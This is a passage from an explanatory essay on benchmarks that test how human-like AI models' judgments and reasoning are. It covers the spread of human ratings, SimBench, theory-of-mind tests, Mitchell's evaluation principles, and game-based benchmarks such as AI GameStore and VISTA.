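A natural remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues tested this in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), using everyday guesses such as how likely it is that an accident on the highway made traffic worse than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 inferences from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on every item.

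At higher temperatures, models often produced endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Telling a model to adopt different personas helped little. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to people's answers, but those of a new group of human participants were closer still.

The models also avoided the middle of the scale. Kamath and colleagues found that people's ratings varied most on inferences of medium likelihood, but usually clustered around a single peak, with no sign of two camps. Each item had fewer than 30 ratings, so the study could have missed camps that weren't fairly distinct. Still, the result suggests that the dress is an unusual case and much everyday disagreement is a matter of degree.

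Other studies found similar results. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), at every temperature tested, three models gave less varied word associations than 100 people did. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated a survey experiment on affordable housing. The average total variation distance between the answers of the model Qwen and people's was 0.561, compared with 0.098 between two matched human samples.

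Training is probably part of the cause. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets, ranging from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. They cite the benchmarking paper as a call for this kind of evaluation. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting an even split between the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0.

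They also compared 13 base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The extra training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agree and lowered them where people disagree most. The benefit disappeared when disagreement reached the equivalent of about a 76/24 split on a two-option question. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the trained versions to state percentages.

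Their explanation relies on the fact that KL divergence depends on its direction. If people split 60/40 and a model always gives the majority answer, the divergence from the human split to the model is infinite, but in the other direction it is only 0.51 nats. Learning to predict text minimises the first quantity, so a model has to give some probability to every answer people give. According to Hu and colleagues, training with human feedback minimises a divergence of the second kind, which lets a model settle on one well-rated answer.

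### Does this reward copying human mistakes?

GPT-5's judgments of games were closer to perfect play than o3's but less like people's, so a ranking by human-likeness puts o3 first even though it is the worse analyst. This is awkward if developers treat the ranking as a target, which they could well do, since CIFAR-10H showed that soft labels are useful for training as well as testing.

The study of games shows both the appeal and the limits of Ying and colleagues' original advice to publish bias-free labels. Collins and colleagues could compare models with both people and perfect play, and the two comparisons gave different rankings. But they could use perfect play as a standard for only 78 of the 121 games, and they had no equivalent standard for how fun a game was. The advice should have been kept for questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on opinion, rather than dropped altogether.

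In their larger comparison, Wu and colleagues found no sign that models differ from people because they perform better. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely in experiments where it did better relative to them, the opposite of the pattern between o3 and GPT-5. However, Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so these results provide little evidence about tasks that most people get wrong.

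Leaving out unwelcome answers can also be a mistake when a model is used to simulate people. On questions about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes, even the best models in *SimBench* often did worse than a prediction that split people evenly across the possible answers, perhaps because developers train models to avoid such views. Avoiding these views might make a model a better adviser, but a health department that used it to predict how a vaccine rumour would spread would be simulating a population with hardly any conspiracy theorists.

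## What kinds of task would show human-like thinking?

The first three recommendations cover how to collect people's answers and score a model against them. Recommendations 4 and 5 cover what to ask, because a benchmark with poor questions could have thousands of human answers for every item and still reveal little about how well a system understands people.

Recommendation 4 is to start from a theory that defines the ability being tested, its parts and the behaviour each part predicts. The designer then writes tasks for each part. As Ying and colleagues point out, the number of possible tasks is unlimited, so a benchmark is useful only if its few tasks support conclusions about the rest. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

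### What the Sally-Anne test leaves out

The paper's main example is theory of mind, and the best-known test of it is a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, a child who has watched all this has to say where Sally will look for the marble. Most three-year-olds say the box, because that is where the marble is. By about five, most say the basket, so they can distinguish Sally's belief from what they know.

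Many benchmark designers have given language models this test or close variants of it, and some researchers have concluded that theory of mind has emerged in these models. Ying and colleagues think the test is far too narrow to support that conclusion. It covers one kind of false belief, whereas people also work out what others want, feel, can see and mean. They cite a 2020 review in which Beaudoin and three colleagues counted 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind in studies of young children. Many of these surely overlap, so a benchmark doesn't have to include them all, but it needs more than one.

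The test also works differently on a model than on a child, because developers train models to do well on such tests and the story appears in many textbooks that a three-year-old hasn't read. A model that receives the story as text may also pass through language skill, since people in stories usually look for things where they left them. In 2000, Paul Bloom and Tim German raised a similar problem with testing children, arguing that passing takes abilities besides theory of mind and that theory of mind involves much more than the test requires.

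A theory helps because it predicts which changes to the story should change the answer. If Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble to the box, she will look in the box. If the story is about a stapler and two filing cabinets instead, nothing important has changed. A system that tracks beliefs should get both versions right, but one that remembers the original story might still answer that Sally will look in the basket when she has seen the move.

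The revised version also cites a 2025 article by Jennifer Hu, Felipe Sosa and Tomer Ullman on why researchers still disagree about theory of mind in language models. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because researchers have not decided whether a model should match people's behaviour, as Ying and colleagues have chosen, or the computations behind it.

Recommendation 4 depends on having a good theory, and psychologists don't always have one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet push a climbing puppet up a hill and another push it down. They preferred the first, apparently because they liked helpers. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helpful scenes. When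 the climber bounced in the other scenes instead, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it down. In 2024 a third group repeated the original study in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper. A benchmark designer who followed Recommendation 4 in 2008 could easily have built a test on the original finding.

### Watching someone choose lunch

Recommendation 5 is to design richer tasks, and the paper's model for these is an experiment that Chris Baker led and published in 2017 with Tenenbaum and two other colleagues. Participants watched an overhead cartoon of someone walking to a food truck for lunch. The trucks could be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican, and a wall hid one of the parking spaces. Participants then rated how much the diner liked each kind of food and what the diner had expected to find behind the wall.

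Suppose a Korean truck is in plain view. The diner walks past it, looks behind the wall, finds a Lebanese truck, then turns back and buys Korean food. An observer would naturally conclude that the diner was hoping for the Mexican truck, which never appears. To work this out, the observer has to combine what the diner could see, what the diner expected and wanted, and how far the diner was willing to walk. Tasks like this, which need several abilities at once, are the first kind that Ying and colleagues recommend.

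Another kind of task reveals information in steps. A researcher could stop the cartoon as the diner reaches the wall. People should then think that Korean food is not the diner's favourite, but be unsure which of the other two is. Seeing the diner turn back should tell them. A human-like model's answers should shift when people's do and by about as much, which is harder to achieve by memorising than a single correct final answer.

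Ying and colleagues also recommend keeping ambiguous items, which many designers throw out because raters disagree about them. Designers could create more of these items by repeatedly altering an item based on earlier participants' answers, then score models against the full distribution of people's answers. For longer tasks, they suggest comparing models with records of people at work, such as lessons between teachers and students or mathematicians' attempts to find a proof.

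In the first version, the authors called for "ecologically valid" tasks in the title of Recommendation 5, meaning tasks that resemble the situations in which people use an ability. They dropped the term from the revised title, and they concede that what is natural for a person may not be natural for a machine. The change makes sense, because their best example isn't very natural for people either, since people don't normally watch a stranger's lunch break from above. The experiment is informative because the researchers control what the diner can see at each step. Footage of a real lunch break would be more lifelike but harder to interpret.

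### Do tests of people work on machines?

Some researchers have a more basic objection: tests built on human psychology may not transfer to AI at all. A bar exam, for example, covers only a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is useful because a person who passes can usually also read a client's letter and notice a wrong date. These abilities may not go together in a machine, so a test that is valid for people may be a poor guide to what else the machine can do. This is a good reason to take seriously the 2025 call, discussed earlier, for tests made specifically for AI.

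Mitchell shares the worry but doesn't want to abandon psychology. She recommends borrowing methods from researchers who study babies and animals, because they can't assume that their subjects think like human adults. Her six principles are to:

1. watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other beings
2. run control experiments that could rule out your favourite explanation
3. vary the test items
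4. ask how the system arrives at its answers
5. separate a lack of ability from a failure to show it
6. study the errors

The classic control experiment involved Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he noticed tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

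Mitchell's group found a modern version of the problem. They gave people and three AI models puzzles in which the solver sees how some coloured grids change, then applies the same change to a new grid. They also asked for the rule behind the change. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules were wrong or depended on something irrelevant, such as the numbers that stood for colours in their input. Scoring only the grids would have hidden this difference, which matters for judging how human-like the models are.

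The revised version of the benchmarking paper moves a long way towards Mitchell's position. Ying and colleagues accept that human mental categories may not carry over to AI, cite all four of the papers on evaluation methods that Mitchell recommends, and expect cognitive science and AI evaluation to develop together. They still start from theories of human thought, which seems right for their purpose. If the parts of theory of mind occur together in people but separately in a model, the model isn't human-like, and a benchmark based on the human theory can show this.

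### From questions to games

Ying's later benchmarks replace questions with games. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, July 2025) proposes testing how quickly a system works out an unfamiliar game. The aim is to see the system build and revise a world model as it plays. A world model is a system's internal picture of the objects, rules and causes in an environment. Most existing tests look instead at what a system learned beforehand from huge datasets.

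They describe this learning with Bayes' rule. Let *e* be what the player has observed, Ω₁ a theory of this particular game and Ω₂ more general knowledge. With two levels, the rule is:

P(Ω₁, Ω₂ | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × P(Ω₂)

A theory of the game is credible if it predicts what the player has seen and fits what the player knows about similar games. Someone who has played one platform game expects falling into a gap to be bad in the next one, and needs hardly any evidence to be sure. This prior knowledge is how people can learn from so few attempts.

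Ying and colleagues set three requirements for the games. The games must have new structures, with rules that are partly hidden or that change during play. Ordinary people must be able to learn them. They must also be diverse, so that some depend on physics, for example, and others on guessing what another player intends. Because any game soon stops being new, Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps producing new ones.

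Ying and colleagues also propose measuring more than the final score, which is a weaker test of human-likeness than how a player explores and learns. Researchers could count how many attempts a player needs to reach average human performance, or map where the player explores. In a 2021 study they cite, people went straight to the places that would help them understand the game, while a standard learning algorithm wandered all over the screen. Another of their examples, AutumnBench, lets the player explore a small world without any goal and then tests what the player has learned. In one of its worlds, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, and the player has to spot a picture that breaks this rule.

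### AI GameStore

In February 2026, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, introduced a benchmark of 100 games and a method for making more. The method has four steps:

1. Collect popular games. The team took the top 100 in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games. A language model then selected games that people can play within minutes and that produce a score.
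2. Have a language model write a simplified version of each game, and test it automatically.
3. Have a person play it and describe what needs fixing, which the language model then fixes. This takes about 30 minutes per game.
4. Rate from 0 to 5 how much the game demands of each of seven abilities, including memory, planning and social reasoning.

The team recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game, giving about 11 players per game. They also tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The game paused while a model processed the screenshots and its own notes, then ran for one second with the keys it had chosen. Two minutes of play therefore took 120 turns, and many models needed at least 20 minutes to finish.

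If *r* is a model's score on one game divided by the median person's score, its overall score on *N* games is:

100 × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

This score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance. A model that matched the median person on nine games but scored 1% of the median on the tenth would get 63, whereas an ordinary average would give it 90.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored a little over 8, and the worst scored about 5. The leading models did about as badly on games that need little timing, so slow reactions were not the main reason for the low scores. In a game about sorting coloured liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped.

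Ying and colleagues report that the models struggled most with memory, planning and learning how a game works. The evidence for these separate weaknesses is thin, because only four of the 100 games mainly test planning, three mainly test learning the rules, and none mainly tests memory. The benchmark also fits the 2025 proposal poorly. Many of its games are versions of hits such as Angry Birds, and the models receive a description of each game, so there is much less to discover.

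The team checked construct validity by comparing the models' rankings on six of the abilities with their rankings on established benchmarks. The planning scores, for instance, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a block-stacking test. But a model that is better at everything will rank high on both tests, whatever they measure. To show that the planning score measures planning, the team would also need to find that it correlates less with tests of other abilities, and they report only correlations between tests of the same ability.

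### Beating the median player

The original scores are badly out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 on the ten public games when Ying's team later ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the original setup. In October 2026, Han, Hu and colleagues reported in *VISTA* that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten the median person on the same ten games.

VISTA is software that stores every image a game produces and lets the model go back to earlier ones or zoom in. Its effect is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules that the 2025 proposal had used as an example. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 out of 100 on the public games with the organisers' software and 99 with VISTA. Adding the image store and zoom to an otherwise similar setup raised the score from 70 to 94. This illustrates Mitchell's fifth principle, that a low score can mean a model lacks an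 ability or only that the test kept it from using one. Some of the weakness in memory that Ying's team saw may have come from the test rather than the models.

Han and colleagues can't rule out that the public games were in the models' training data. The other 90 games in AI GameStore are private and would be a better test.

Winning all 100 games would show that a system plays at a human level, but not that it plays like a human. On ARC-AGI-3 the two goals conflict, because players get extra credit for finishing a level in fewer actions than people do. Claude Opus 5.0 earned a perfect score with 57% fewer actions than first-time human players, which is evidence that it does not play as a human beginner does.

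AI GameStore could support a better test of how human-like a model's thinking is, because the team tracked scores second by second on the public games. People improved steadily, while the models often stalled early. Researchers could also check whether the same games are hard for models and people, and whether a model makes beginners' mistakes and then stops making them. In the liquid-sorting game, GPT-5.2 made such mistakes but didn't stop. Researchers would need more than 11 players per game to make these comparisons.
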